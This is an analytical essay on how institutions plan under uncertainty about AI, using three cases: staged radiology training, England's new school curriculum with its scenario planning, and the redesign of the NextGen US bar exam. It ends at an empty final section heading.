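Suppose a health service can train 100 specialists for 100 units of money. Their work is worth 300 units if demand for them lasts and nothing if AI replaces them.

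The service could instead train them in two stages. A general stage costs 40, and finishing the training costs another 70. Anyone who stops after the general stage can do other medical work, which is worth 30 if the whole group stops. The full training costs 110 this way instead of 100, and the extra 10 is the price of the option to stop.

| Plan | Net result if demand lasts | Net result if AI replaces the specialists |
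|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | +200 | −100 |
| Cancel the training | 0 | 0 |
| Two stages, with a reliable signal at the mid-point | +190 | −10 |
| Two stages, no signal, and everyone finishes | +190 | −110 |

With a reliable signal, the two-stage plan has a largest regret of only 10, against 100 for full commitment and 200 for cancelling.

Let *p* be the probability that AI replaces the specialists. The expected results are:

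- full commitment: 200 − 300*p*
- cancelling: 0
- two stages with a reliable signal: 190 − 200*p*

The two-stage plan beats full commitment if *p* is above 10%, and beats cancelling if *p* is below 95%. If officials could only commit or cancel, cancelling would become the better choice once *p* passed 67%. An official who thought replacement 30% likely and another who thought it 80% likely would then disagree about whether to train anyone at all, but both should accept the two-stage plan.

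The example also gives a figure for quasi-option value, the value of the chance to learn. At a *p* of 20%, the two-stage plan has an expected result of 150 if a reliable signal is coming. If no signal is coming, the best the service can do with the same plan is to let everyone finish, for an expected result of 130. The quasi-option value is therefore 20 units, twice the extra cost of training in stages.

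### If the signal is late or wrong

The case for the two-stage plan depends on learning something useful by the mid-point. If no reliable signal arrives by then and everyone finishes, the plan is 10 units worse than full commitment in both futures. If *s* is the probability that a signal arrives in time, and everyone finishes when it doesn't, the plan beats full commitment only when *p* × *s* is above 10%. When *p* is 20%, *s* must be above 50%. Ord expects uncertainty to last until the events are upon us, which weakens the case for relying on such a signal.

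Now suppose a signal always arrives but is right only 80% of the time, whether or not replacement is coming. Some trainees will then stop when the country needs them or finish when it doesn't. The expected result falls to 150 − 180*p*, and the two-stage plan is the best of the three only if *p* is between about 42% and 83%. Someone who thought replacement 30% likely would now do better to return to full commitment.

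CheXNet would have been such a false alarm. A health service that had agreed to stop training radiologists once AI beat them on a published test might have stopped in 2017, shortly before a decade of shortages. It would have done better to watch signals closer to the job, such as the share of scans that AI reports alone, whether public insurers start to pay for those scans, and whether malpractice insurers cover them. These signals would be more accurate than a test result but would give less warning.

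Radiology training already has stages, but they don't fall in the most useful places. The Mallinckrodt Institute of Radiology's *Match Day 2026* (2026) describes three years of core rotations across diagnostic radiology before trainees choose a subspecialty. If AI had taken over reading images, much of what someone learned in those years would be worth little to them if they left for another field. A general stage would hold its value better if radiology shared it with other specialties. Gans and two fellow economists once suggested that a combined radiologist and pathologist might emerge, which would give the two specialties a reason to train together.

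The second stage also couldn't simply be shortened as AI improved. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that doctors can't safely hand over a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the software is wrong. The mammography trial supports this, since trained specialists missed cancers when the software failed to mark them. As long as a human has to check the AI, that person needs most of a radiologist's training.

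The example also leaves out the trainees' interests. If the health service stopped their training halfway, they would already have spent years on it and often borrowed heavily. Fewer people would apply on those terms unless the service guaranteed them another post. The 30 units of alternative work therefore have to be real jobs, which someone must arrange in advance.

### Why closing a programme is not the same as waiting

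A health service that closes its training programme until it knows more about AI loses much of what it would need to reopen it. Teachers leave for other hospitals or retire, accreditation lapses, and funding goes to other departments. Dixit and Pindyck's firm, by contrast, can put off building its factory without losing the opportunity to build it later. American programmes struggle to grow even while they are open. The New York programme director told RSNA that taking on more trainees is very difficult without a large increase in federal funding, and a medical school dean added that most academic institutions are already short of radiologists.

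Suppose American programmes had taken Hinton's advice and admitted nobody from the 2018 Match onwards. By APDR's figures, they actually admitted about 4,400 people between 2018 and 2021, equal to more than a tenth of all the radiologists practising in 2022. Those people were due to qualify between 2023 and 2026, so the country would have had to manage without them during the present shortage. Even if every programme had reopened in time for the 2027 Match, the first new radiologists would not have qualified until 2032, and by then the country would have lost more than 10,000 in total.

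The invented example understates the harm of cancelling, because it treats cancelling as a decision about one class of 100 people. Suppose the service will know within a year whether demand will last or AI will replace the specialists, but a closed programme needs another four years to reopen. A one-year pause then means losing five classes. If demand lasts, the service forgoes 1,000 units. If AI does replace the specialists, the pause saves only the 100 units the service would have lost on one class, because it would have stopped admissions the next year anyway. Closing now therefore beats full commitment only if *p* is above 91%, compared with 67% when a pause meant losing one class.

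Admitting a smaller class is a safer way to hedge. If the service admitted 70 people instead of 100, it would reduce its possible losses on that class by roughly a third while keeping its teachers and accreditation. It could return to a full class the following year if it had kept the funding for the other 30 places.

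## England's school curriculum: planning with scenarios

A health service can change its intake of trainees every year, but a national curriculum commits a whole country's children at once. England is rewriting its curriculum for the first time since 2013, and teachers will start using the new version in September 2028. A child who begins Year 1 that month, aged five, will finish Year 13 in the summer of 2041.

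### From review to classroom

In July 2024 the British government asked Becky Francis, a professor of education, to lead an independent review of what pupils in England learn up to age 19 and how exams test it. The review received more than 7,000 responses to its call for evidence. Its final report, *Building a world-class curriculum for all* (Curriculum and Assessment Review, 2025), proposed "evolution not revolution". Ministers accepted many of its recommendations on the day it appeared.

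The timetable below combines the UK government's *Government Response to the Curriculum and Assessment Review* (2025) with the Department for Education's *Education for all* (2026), the consultation on the draft curriculum. Most pupils take GCSEs at 16, and many go on to A levels at 18.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | The review begins |
| November 2025 | The panel reports and the government responds |
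| 30 November 2026 | Consultation opens on the draft curriculum and the first GCSE subjects |
| Summer 2027 | The government publishes the final curriculum |
| September 2028 | Schools start teaching it |
| September 2029 and 2030 | New GCSE courses start in two phases, with first exams in 2031 and 2032 |
| September 2031 and 2032 | Matching A-level courses start, with first exams in 2033 and 2034 |

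The government originally aimed to publish the final curriculum by spring 2027, which would have given schools four terms to prepare. In October 2026, Tes' *National curriculum consultation delayed until 'later this year'* (2026) reported that the draft was late. Publication has now moved to the summer, but teaching will still start on the original date, so schools will have about three terms to prepare.

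The panel had suggested introducing the curriculum in stages. Ministers decided to start every subject together, partly because a phased start can disrupt teaching. This means they can't use what they learn from earlier subjects to correct later ones. A change of government could also affect the plan. *Curriculum and assessment reform timelines* (2026), from the exam board OCR, shows a general election by August 2029 at the latest, just before the first new GCSE courses begin.

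### Where the forecasts fall in one child's schooling

A child who starts Year 1 in September 2028 will begin GCSE courses in 2037, sit GCSE exams in 2039 and start Year 13 in 2040. If they retire at 68, they will do so in about 2091.

The Metaculus median for the first general AI system is November 2030, when this child will be in Year 3. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038 (Year 10 or 11), and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040 (Year 12 or 13). The LEAP panel's median for AI that outdoes most experts at non-physical work is 2050, when the child will be about 27.

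The curriculum may not change much in the meantime. Schools will have used the present one for 14 years when they replace it. If its successor lasts as long, the one after that will arrive in 2042, a year after this child leaves school. The UK government says it will consider light-touch updates between full reviews, especially in fast-changing subjects such as computing, but it hasn't committed to a schedule.

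### What pupils will learn about AI

The Curriculum and Assessment Review panel found few references to AI in the current curriculum. The computing programme for pupils aged 14 to 16 consists of three bullet points. The panel said AI's long-term impact was uncertain and wanted pupils to understand how AI works, what it can and can't do, and how to use it without becoming dependent on it.

The panel wrote that subject knowledge "remains the best investment" in preparing young people for change, and it did not want schools to replace traditional subjects with training in technology. In a footnote, it said it preferred the term "digital literacy" to "digital skills" because skills alone can date quickly, so pupils also need to know how the systems work. The panel also wanted to keep exams, partly because generative AI makes other kinds of assessment less secure.

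The draft follows this advice fairly closely. According to the Department for Education's *Major National Curriculum overhaul* (2026), primary pupils will learn to recognise misleading content, and secondary pupils will study bias and how algorithms and AI-generated material shape what they see. A broader computing GCSE will combine programming with practical work on data and AI. The Department for Education's *New curriculum makes school unmissable and builds vital skills* (2026) also lists possible vocational GCSEs, including one in data and AI.

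The optional courses will probably reach a minority. *The Playful Classroom* (2026), an article from a games-industry education programme that welcomes the draft, reports that only about 5% of girls take the existing computer science GCSE, and that girls make up 23% of those who do. If the year group has as many boys as girls, about one pupil in nine takes the subject. For most children, the compulsory lessons in computing, English and citizenship will matter more than the new GCSE.

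### How scenario planning works

The Colorado River analysts could test their plans against thousands of computer-generated futures because they had a model of the river, but nobody has a model that connects a syllabus to the life of a 30-year-old in 2053. Scenario planners describe perhaps three to five futures in words, in enough detail for people to argue about what they would do in each.

Herman Kahn, an American strategist, brought the word *scenario* into planning while studying nuclear war at RAND in the 1950s. The best-known example from business is the oil company Shell. Pierre Wack, who led the work there in the early 1970s, described it in two articles for the *Harvard Business Review* (1985). Shell's first scenarios combined high and low values of the obvious uncertainties, and managers found little in them to act on. The planners then looked at what the oil-producing countries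 wanted. Some already earned more than they could usefully spend and so had good reason to pump less, which made a steep rise in the oil price look almost inevitable.

Wack's team presented this to Shell's senior managers in September 1972. War broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, and by January the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. The planners had seen that the market couldn't go on as managers expected, though they hadn't foreseen the war. Wack compared the situation to heavy rain at the head of the Ganges, which lets people downstream know several days ahead that a flood is coming. He called such developments *predetermined elements* and distinguished them from genuine uncertainties.

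This is weak evidence for the method, because it is a single success and the best-known account comes from the man who led the work. But other organisations soon adopted the method. According to the Japan Economic Foundation, several member governments of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, launched a scenario project in the late 1970s. It covered energy, social change and relations with developing countries.

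Methods vary, but for a curriculum the steps would be roughly these:

1. Planners name the decision and the date that matters. Here the decision is what to teach from 2028, and the date is 2041, when the first Year 1 children leave.
2. They list the forces at work and separate the predetermined from the uncertain. The number of 18-year-olds in 2041 is largely predetermined, because those children are already alive.
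3. They pick the two or three uncertainties that would do most to change the decision, such as how far AI replaces office work and whether children still learn mainly in schools.
4. They combine different outcomes into a few futures and drop any combination that contradicts itself.
5. They write each future as a chain of causes that starts from the present.
6. They test every option in every future and redesign the options that fail badly.
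7. They choose signposts that would show which future was getting closer.

People judge a forecast by whether it comes true, but a scenario that never happens can still be useful if it exposes a weakness in the plan while there is time to fix it. The scenarios therefore have to differ in ways that affect the decision. "Fast, medium and slow AI" would be a poor set, because officials would probably treat the middle one as the forecast and ignore the others.

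Detailed stories can also mislead people about probability. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe a test they gave to professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although a break with an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. A vivid account of AI in 2041 could have the same effect on a minister, since every added detail makes the story more convincing but less likely to come true.

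### Official scenarios for schools and for AI

In 2020 the OECD published four scenarios for schooling that look ahead to about 2040. They update an earlier set from 2001.

- *Schooling extended*: more people spend longer in formal education. Technology makes lessons more individual, but schools, year groups and qualifications survive.
- *Education outsourced*: the traditional school system breaks down. Families choose from a market of private, home-based and online provision.
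- *Schools as learning hubs*: schools remain but open themselves to their communities. Teaching varies widely, and local people and organisations share in it.
- *Learn as you go*: AI and other digital tools let people learn anywhere at any time. The distinction between formal education and everyday learning disappears.

Many teachers would probably like to work in the third of these futures. De Bruyckere (2026), in *Which future should we prepare education for?*, warns readers to separate what they want from what might happen, since preferring a future doesn't make it more likely.

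The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, produced a set of AI scenarios in 2023. The scenarios vary five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Highly capable open-source systems cause serious harm through accidents and misuse, though they could also bring large benefits |
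| AI disrupts the workforce | Firms use capable but narrow systems to automate jobs, and the public turns against them |
| AI "Wild West" | Many groups run moderately capable systems, and the authorities struggle to contain fraud and other misuse |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | Very capable general systems spread quickly through the economy, and nobody can be sure that they are safe |
| AI disappoints | Systems improve only a little, and many businesses struggle to use them |

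An education ministry would need to make two changes to this set before using it. The last scenario is already out of date, because it has the leading systems only just moving beyond the generative AI of 2023 by the end of the decade. A better version for 2026 would keep the struggling businesses but assume capable AI. American hospitals, for example, were slow to use radiology software that performed well in tests. The set also stops in 2030, when the first Year 1 children will be seven, so planners have to extend each scenario to 2041.

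### Testing three choices

Combining the two sets gives three futures for 2041. They are illustrations, and a ministry would want to write its own.

In the first, *slow uptake*, AI can do a great deal but employers adopt it gradually. Most jobs are still recognisable, and pupils still sit exams at 16 and 18. This is the *schooling extended* scenario on a long timeline.

In *disrupted work*, firms automate much of their office work in the 2030s. Adults retrain several times, often at schools that have become learning hubs.

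In *AI everywhere*, transformative AI arrives by about 2030. By 2041, AI does most intellectual work better than people, children learn mainly from AI systems, and employers mostly ignore school qualifications.

The table gives a rough judgement of how three curriculum choices would turn out.

| Choice | Slow uptake | Disrupted work | AI everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge and literacy | Valuable, much as today | Makes retraining easier | Worth less in wages, still useful in private and civic life |
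| Lessons in particular AI tools | Useful for a few years | Mostly out of date by 2041 | Out of date by 2041 |
| Early specialisation in one occupation | A good start, with some risk later | Depends on the occupation | Depends on the occupation; physical work may last longer |

Broad knowledge and literacy hold up best overall, though they aren't the best choice in every future. In the third future, it may be that no ordinary school curriculum prepares people well for work, but the regret from teaching broad knowledge is small because the other two choices do little better. Literacy becomes more important if schooling breaks down, because a child who can't read well will struggle to learn without a teacher.

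The case for broad knowledge combines two claims. The first is that people understand new ideas by relating them to what they already know, which the UK government cites as a reason to keep a knowledge-rich curriculum. Better AI doesn't make that less true. The second is that employers will keep paying for knowledge, which AI could well make false. Even then, someone who knew no history or biology would find it hard to notice when an AI system was wrong. But "broad knowledge" is such a loose instruction that a ministry could accept all of this and still not know whether to keep a given topic in chemistry.

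Teaching particular tools does worst because the tools change faster than the curriculum. The first lessons come 22 months after the draft's publication. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every seven months, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete will grow about ninefold over that period. If it doubles every four months, the length will grow about 45-fold.

Technical knowledge has lost value quickly even without AI. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Noray (2020) found that American graduates in applied subjects such as engineering and computer science start with a large earnings advantage, which shrinks by more than half in their first decade of work. They attribute this to new technology making older skills obsolete.

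Pupils will nevertheless use AI, and lessons that never mention a real system would be hard to follow. A ministry can put ideas that last in the statutory curriculum, such as why a system trained on biased data gives biased answers, and put examples from current software in optional lesson materials. Oak National Academy, a public body, supplies such materials free to schools and can replace them without waiting for Parliament or the exam boards. A statutory curriculum can be too general, though. The three bullet points for older pupils in the present computing curriculum haven't gone badly out of date, but they are so vague that schools teach very different things.

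### General and vocational education over a working life

Early specialisation is harder to judge, and it is a current issue in England. The government wants vocational subjects to have the same status as academic ones, and about a million young people are not in education, employment or training. The education secretary told MPs that V Levels, a new type of vocational qualification for students over 16, would start in 2027 (Parallel Parliament, *Curriculum and Assessment Review*, 2025).

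The best-known evidence on the long-term effects comes from Hanushek, Schwerdt, Woessmann and colleagues (2017), in *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle*. They suspected that vocational training helps people into their first job but leaves them less able to adapt when technology changes. To test this, they used a mid-1990s survey of 11 countries to compare the employment of men with general and vocational schooling at different ages.

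Comparing the two groups at one age would be misleading, because different kinds of people choose each route. The study instead measures how the gap between them changes with age:

change in gap = (*V*old − *G*old) − (*V*young − *G*young)

*V* and *G* are the employment rates of men with vocational and general schooling. In an invented example, *V* is 90% and *G* is 80% among young men, while *V* is 55% and *G* is 65% among older men. The gap, *V* − *G*, falls by 20 points, from +10 to −10.

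Hanushek and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. Men with vocational schooling were more likely to have a job when young, but the advantage shrank with age and then reversed. The effect was strongest in Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, which have large apprenticeship systems, and there the reversal came at about age 50. Austrian records of workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed showed a similar pattern, which supports the finding because a closure puts people out of work whatever their abilities.

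The main weakness is that each man was surveyed only once. A 60-year-old in 1995 had left school in about 1950, when vocational schools may have been worse or attracted different pupils. The method assumes that such differences between the two routes stayed much the same over the decades. Working longer also doesn't always mean earning more. In Switzerland, higher pay early in life outweighed the later losses.

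A more basic objection is that all this evidence comes from past technologies, which mostly replaced manual and routine work, whereas AI is advancing fastest at work done on a computer. An electrician may be safer in 2041 than an analyst with an excellent general education, which would reverse the historical pattern. The study's explanation would still partly hold, because it concerns how easily people learn a new occupation, not how safe their first one is, but retraining only helps if there are other jobs to move into.

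The trade-off also depends on AI timelines. A student who takes a vocational course at 16 in 2028 will turn 50 in 2062. On a long timeline, the late-career penalty could matter a great deal. If AI transforms the labour market in the early 2030s, the pattern from the 1990s will be almost useless for predicting that student's life at 50, but the student would still benefit from a few years of early wages. Short timelines therefore strengthen the case for vocational courses that lead quickly to a job, but only for teenagers who are close to leaving school.

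England's plans commit pupils less than a German apprenticeship does. One vocational GCSE among eight or nine subjects isn't the kind of specialisation that Hanushek and colleagues studied. The UK government expects a V Level to be about the size of an A level, so that a student can take one alongside academic subjects. A student who combines them gives up some depth but keeps the option to change direction at 18.

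### Whether foresight improves decisions

Education ministries already do a lot of this kind of work. In the same week that England published its draft, the OECD released *Strategic Foresight for Future-Fit Education Policy*, a study of 27 education systems. According to De Bruyckere's summary, 26 of them analyse past trends, 19 describe a future they would like to bring about, 18 scan for early signs of change and 17 use alternative scenarios.

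The OECD found only limited evidence that these exercises help. Researchers can count how many people read and discuss a report, and the OECD identified cases in which foresight influenced a particular policy. It is much harder to establish whether foresight made the policy better. A country has one curriculum at a time, so researchers have nothing to compare it with. The results also take decades to appear, and by then nobody can say what ministers would have done without the scenarios.

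De Bruyckere finds it ironic that governments deal with uncertainty by using methods whose own success is uncertain, but thinks they should evaluate these methods more carefully, not abandon them. That seems reasonable, since a few workshops cost very little compared with retraining a country's teachers. Scenarios are worth having even if they only occasionally improve a decision. But their results don't justify much confidence, and a ministry shouldn't treat a choice as safe just because it seemed sound in an afternoon's discussion.

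Timing is easier to get right. De Bruyckere notes that foresight published just after a major decision comes too late to influence it. England's consultation closes on 7 February 2027. Scenarios that officials discuss before then could still change the draft, while later ones could only inform a light-touch update or the next full review.

### Estonia's faster route

Estonia has tried to get AI into schools without rewriting its curriculum first. In February 2025 its president announced AI Leap, a programme funded jointly by the state and private companies. The first stage, due to begin that September, was to give about 20,000 tenth- and eleventh-grade pupils access to AI tools and train 3,000 teachers. The name recalls Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet into Estonian schools in the 1990s.

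Estonia planned a lead time of about seven months, compared with more than four years in England. It could move so quickly because it was buying software and training teachers, and did not have to agree on new subject content or write new exams. It can also change supplier or stop when a contract ends, which makes the programme far easier to correct than a curriculum, but the programme postpones the larger question of what children should learn.

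Enrolment figures can't show whether the pupils learn more. Researchers at the University of Tartu and Stanford University set out to study this with data from the programme's pupils. A trial elsewhere suggests that the answer will depend heavily on the software. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school different kinds of help with mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice sessions than pupils without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A second version, which gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

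A country that had handed out the ordinary chatbot could have seen excellent classwork for a year before discovering the problem in the exam results. Estonia could respond by changing the software for the next school year. England could run similar trials before 2028, since schools don't need a new national curriculum to test a tutoring program with a few hundred pupils.

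## The American bar exam: a ten-year redesign overtaken by AI

England's new curriculum will take a little over four years from the start of a review to the classroom. Redesigning the exam that most American lawyers must pass has taken twice as long. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a non-profit that writes exam material for nearly all US states and territories, began the redesign in January 2018. Candidates first sat the new exam, the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination, in July 2026, and the last states to adopt it will switch in July 2028.

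ChatGPT appeared halfway through the redesign, after NCBE had finished its research into what new lawyers do and published a draft of what the exam would cover.

### From task force to first sitting

Most of the dates below come from a history of the project in NCBE's magazine, The Bar Examiner (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2018 | NCBE sets up a task force |
| August–September 2019 | More than 14,000 lawyers answer a survey about the work of new lawyers |
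| January 2021 | NCBE's board approves the task force's recommendations |
| March 2022 | NCBE publishes draft outlines of the subjects and skills |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI reports that GPT-4 has passed the old exam |
| May 2023 | NCBE publishes the final outlines |
| Autumn 2023 | The first students who could take the new exam start law school |
| 2024 | More than 2,000 people who have just taken the old exam sit a full-length trial of the new one |
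| July 2026 | First sitting, in ten states and territories |
| February 2028 | Last sitting of the old exam |
| July 2028 | Family law becomes a full subject, and the last states switch |

The exam's content is based on the 2019 survey. A licensing body needs evidence that its test matches the job, so it asks practitioners what newcomers do and need to know. NCBE's researchers spent about ten months preparing the questions and two months collecting answers. They asked about software such as word processors, research platforms and translation tools, according to IAALS's *Bar Examiners Task Force Releases Phase 2 Report on National Practice Analysis* (2020), but no lawyer was yet using a chatbot to draft a contract.

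Before its 2019 survey, NCBE had last studied the job in 2012, according to The Bar Examiner. Almost seven years passed between the 2019 survey and the first sitting of the new exam. If NCBE repeated the survey in 2027 and took as long to act on it, candidates would first sit the revised exam in 2034.

### GPT-4 and the old exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated version of the old exam, scoring in the top tenth of candidates. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom tenth. The legal scholar Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues put GPT-4's total at about 297 out of 400. States that use the old exam now require between 260 and 270 to pass.

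Eric Martínez, then at MIT, disputed the ranking in a 2024 paper. It seemed to compare GPT-4 with February candidates, many of whom had failed the previous July. In New York, for example, 41% of candidates passed in February 2026 and 67% in July, according to NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026). Martínez estimated that GPT-4 would have ranked below the 69th percentile of July candidates. Among those who passed, he put it at about the 48th percentile overall and about the 15th on the essays.

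Newer models soon made the argument look dated. In 2025, professors at the University of Maryland's law school gave OpenAI's o3 model grades from B to A+ on eight of their final exams.

A good mark on the bar exam is still weak evidence that a model can do a lawyer's job, just as CheXNet's test results were weak evidence that it could do a radiologist's. Examiners can rely on a small sample of questions because people who answer them well can usually do related tasks the exam doesn't cover, but this may not be true of software.

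### Which design choices have aged well

NextGen covers eight subjects, such as contracts and evidence, and seven skills, including research, writing, client counselling and negotiation. It lasts nine hours, three fewer than the old exam. NCBE planned to devote about 40% of the time to standalone multiple-choice questions, a quarter to sets of questions about a single scenario, and a third to longer tasks.

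The shift away from memorised law looks sensible now that a lawyer can get a summary of almost any rule in seconds, but NCBE's trials suggest that looking up rules can't fully replace knowing them. Participants who were given the Federal Rules of Evidence took longer, scored no better, and mostly used the rules to check their answers rather than to compose them. NCBE decided not to give candidates general access to such material. Lawyers who check an AI system's drafts will also need to know some law already, just as radiologists need their training to check software.

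The emphasis on research and drafting has held up less consistently. Language models do both quickly, so new lawyers will probably do less of either unaided. NBI's *8am's 2026 Legal Industry Report Looks at The Legal Profession's AI Moment* reports a survey by a legal software company in which 69% of legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools for work, up from 31% a year earlier. The company has a commercial interest in that finding, but employers' expectations also suggest that AI use is widespread. In a Bloomberg Law survey described in ABA Journal's *New lawyers are expected to be AI savvy, new study shows*, 76% of practising lawyers expected graduates to be able to check the citations in AI-generated material, while only 14% expected skill in writing prompts.

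Client skills and professional judgement may last longer. Leaders of six large firms said in National Law Review's *What Top Law Firms Say New Lawyers Need in the AI Era* (2026) that AI makes judgement more important, though their firms sell lawyers' judgement and so have an interest in saying so. The new exam rewards some of it. Teachers whose students took the first sitting now advise colleagues to have students pick out the strongest or weakest argument in a case, according to Law School Academic Support Blog's *Bar Prep in the Big Easy* (2026). This is also useful practice for judging a draft written by another person or a machine.

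NCBE has made few changes in response to AI. The seven skills do not include using AI or checking its work, and the magazine's history of the project records no change prompted by AI. When NCBE (2026) announced in May 2026 that the exam was ready, it promised that the exam would reflect "many of the key changes affecting legal practice" but did not mention AI. In *Next-Gen Bar Exam Must Tackle Google Schools and the Digital Native Myth*, law librarians de Perio Wittman and Brown called for the exam to test basic computing, such as converting a Word document to PDF and removing damaging metadata. Tasks tied to particular software would date quickly, but lawyers will still need to check documents before sending them to clients, whatever program produced them.

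### Delivery by computer

The worst problem at the first sitting was a network failure, unrelated to AI, at a convention centre in Yakima, Washington. It prevented 647 of the about 3,318 people registered, almost one in five, from taking the exam. NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) attributes the failure to the venue and maintains that the exam platform worked as designed.

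Critics blame the design as well. In 2022 NCBE chose to have candidates use their own laptops at sites run by each state. Commercial test centres would have had more uniform equipment, but they have fewer seats, so the exam would have run over a longer period and needed many more questions. In ABA Journal's *Washington calls off bar exam after NextGen UBE has tech issues* (2026), Deborah Jones Merritt, an expert on bar exams, said many people had predicted trouble in large convention centres. She asked what would happen in New York, which has about 10,000 candidates each July.

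NCBE had also refused requests from some educators and state officials to postpone the launch, as JD Journal's *NCBE Stands Firm on 2026 Launch of New National Bar Exam* (2025) reported. Its trials, which involved more than 10,000 people, did not prevent the failure in Yakima. Since July, NCBE has advised states to arrange backups that don't depend on a venue's main network. Moving to computers makes the questions easier to change later, but it also added a way for the whole exam to fail that didn't exist with pencil and paper.

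### Making a long-lived exam easier to revise

Some parts of the exam already change faster than others. NCBE published a blueprint 13 months before the first sitting, and it covers only the first two sittings, in July 2026 and February 2027. Adding a subject takes much longer. In October 2023, NCBE announced that family law would become a full subject in July 2028, four years and nine months later.

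In the meantime, every exam includes a longer task on family law that comes with the legal materials candidates need, so they don't have to memorise the subject first. NCBE could use this quicker method to introduce AI too. It could give candidates an AI-drafted memo and the relevant cases, and ask them to find the memo's mistakes. Law schools wouldn't need a new compulsory course, and NCBE could drop the task if the tools changed.

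More frequent surveys would help too. NCBE doesn't need 14,000 responses to notice a large change. A random sample of 1,500 lawyers has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, so it would easily detect a jump from 31% to 69%. A short survey every year or two could cover technology and the tasks firms give junior lawyers, with a full study about once a decade. But surveys only describe current work, so they would not remove the delay in building new questions.

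Another approach is to divide the exam into parts that examiners can replace separately. NextGen instead mixes types of question in each session, and The Bar Examiner (2026) explains that candidates receive a single score, with no section scores. Mixing law and skills resembles real legal work, but it means that NCBE can't remove the drafting tasks without changing what the whole score measures. Nevada has split its exam into three steps. In the first sitting of the multiple-choice step, 76% of candidates passed, according to ABA Journal's *Large majority of test-takers pass first step of new three-pronged Nevada bar*. Because the steps are separate, Nevada can rewrite its test of practical skills without changing the multiple-choice paper.

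A separate state bar exam has drawbacks. In *Some thoughts on the Washington bar exam fiasco*, the law professor Derek Muller points out that other states don't accept results from Nevada's exam, and that a large national pool of candidates makes scoring more accurate.

### Keeping scores comparable

Examiners keep different versions of a test comparable through *equating*, a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Suppose two versions share 20 questions. If both groups of candidates average 14 out of 20 on the shared questions, the groups are about equally able. If the first group then averages 65% on the rest of its version and the second group 62%, the second version was probably harder, and examiners adjust its scores upwards. NCBE's *July 2026 Washington NextGen UBE Makeup Exam Information* (2026) explains that NCBE fixed the adjustment for Washington's later sitting before anyone took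 it, so candidates were not competing with one another.

Equating works only while both versions of the exam measure the same abilities. A candidate who writes an excellent memo alone may be poor at finding errors in an AI system's memo, and adjusting for difficulty can't make those two scores equivalent. Examiners can reduce the problem by changing the exam gradually. If NCBE replaced a tenth of it every two years, nine-tenths would always be available to link one version to the next, and half the exam could be new after ten years. Small errors in linking would build up, though, so the standard for passing in 2037 might differ slightly from the standard in 2027.

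The switch to NextGen was a much bigger change. NCBE linked the two exams through the 2024 trial, in which everyone had also taken the old exam. The first pass rates are not alarming. Between July 2025 and July 2026, Maryland's rate rose from 63% to 69% and Connecticut's from 58% to 63%, while Missouri's fell from 79% to 77%. Over the same year, rates fell in most states that kept the old exam, including New York and Texas, and the national average on its multiple-choice test dropped by 1.7 points, according to NCBE's *News & Resources*. The new exam may be slightly easier to pass, or candidates may have prepared harder because it was unfamiliar, but one sitting isn't enough to tell.

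The gradual changeover also treats some candidates unequally. NCBE's *NextGen UBE Minimum Passing Scores* lists state pass marks from 610 to 620, so a score of 612 is enough in Missouri but not in Maryland. Florida and New York will not accept transferred NextGen scores from before July 2028, according to *NextGen Bar Exam*, a guide from the exam-preparation company Crushendo.

Law schools also limit how quickly the exam can change. A law degree usually takes three years, and students choose courses partly by what the exam covers. NCBE finished its outlines a few months before the first affected students enrolled. This was fair to the students, but it fixed the content three years before anyone was tested on it. To revise the exam with less notice, NCBE would have to test skills that students already practise or base questions on materials supplied in the exam room.

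### Licences without the exam

Some states let candidates qualify as lawyers without taking the bar exam. Oregon launched its Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination in 2024. Candidates complete 675 hours of legal work under an experienced lawyer and submit a portfolio, including written work, for examiners to grade. The Utah State Bar's *Overview of Application and Admission Process* lists Utah's route as the "Alternate Path".

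Unlike an exam, supervised practice stays current without a redesign. If firms start using a new research tool in March, candidates can be using it in April, without waiting for a new survey or exam blueprint. But portfolios are hard to compare, because one candidate may spend 675 hours on demanding cases with an attentive supervisor and another may spend them on routine forms. Examiners may also find it hard to tell how much of a portfolio AI wrote.

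There is little evidence on the results. Merritt suggested in the ABA Journal that the second anniversary of Oregon's program, in May 2026, would be a good time to publish pass rates and other data. Even that data would not show whether lawyers licensed this way serve clients as well as others do. Muller proposes a better test, which is to compare later complaints and disciplinary cases against lawyers whom Washington admitted without an exam in 2020 with those against other groups of lawyers.

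Washington now has another such group to study. On 6 August 2026, nine days after the failed exam, the state's Supreme Court ordered that affected candidates could apply for a licence without taking it. *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund* (Hill, 2026) reports that 171 people took a later sitting instead. A waiver doesn't produce a score that other states will accept, so the state bar will let lawyers admitted this way sit the exam in 2027 (WSBA, 2026). In *July Bar Exam Update*, state bar leaders Nevitt and Adewale (2026) acknowledged that people would disagree about the order and said they were pursuing an independent review of the failure.

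State supreme courts control admission to the profession, and they can change the rules far faster than NCBE can rewrite the exam questions. Replacing the exam took more than eight years, but the courts could suspend it for one group within days.

### The exam on short and long timelines

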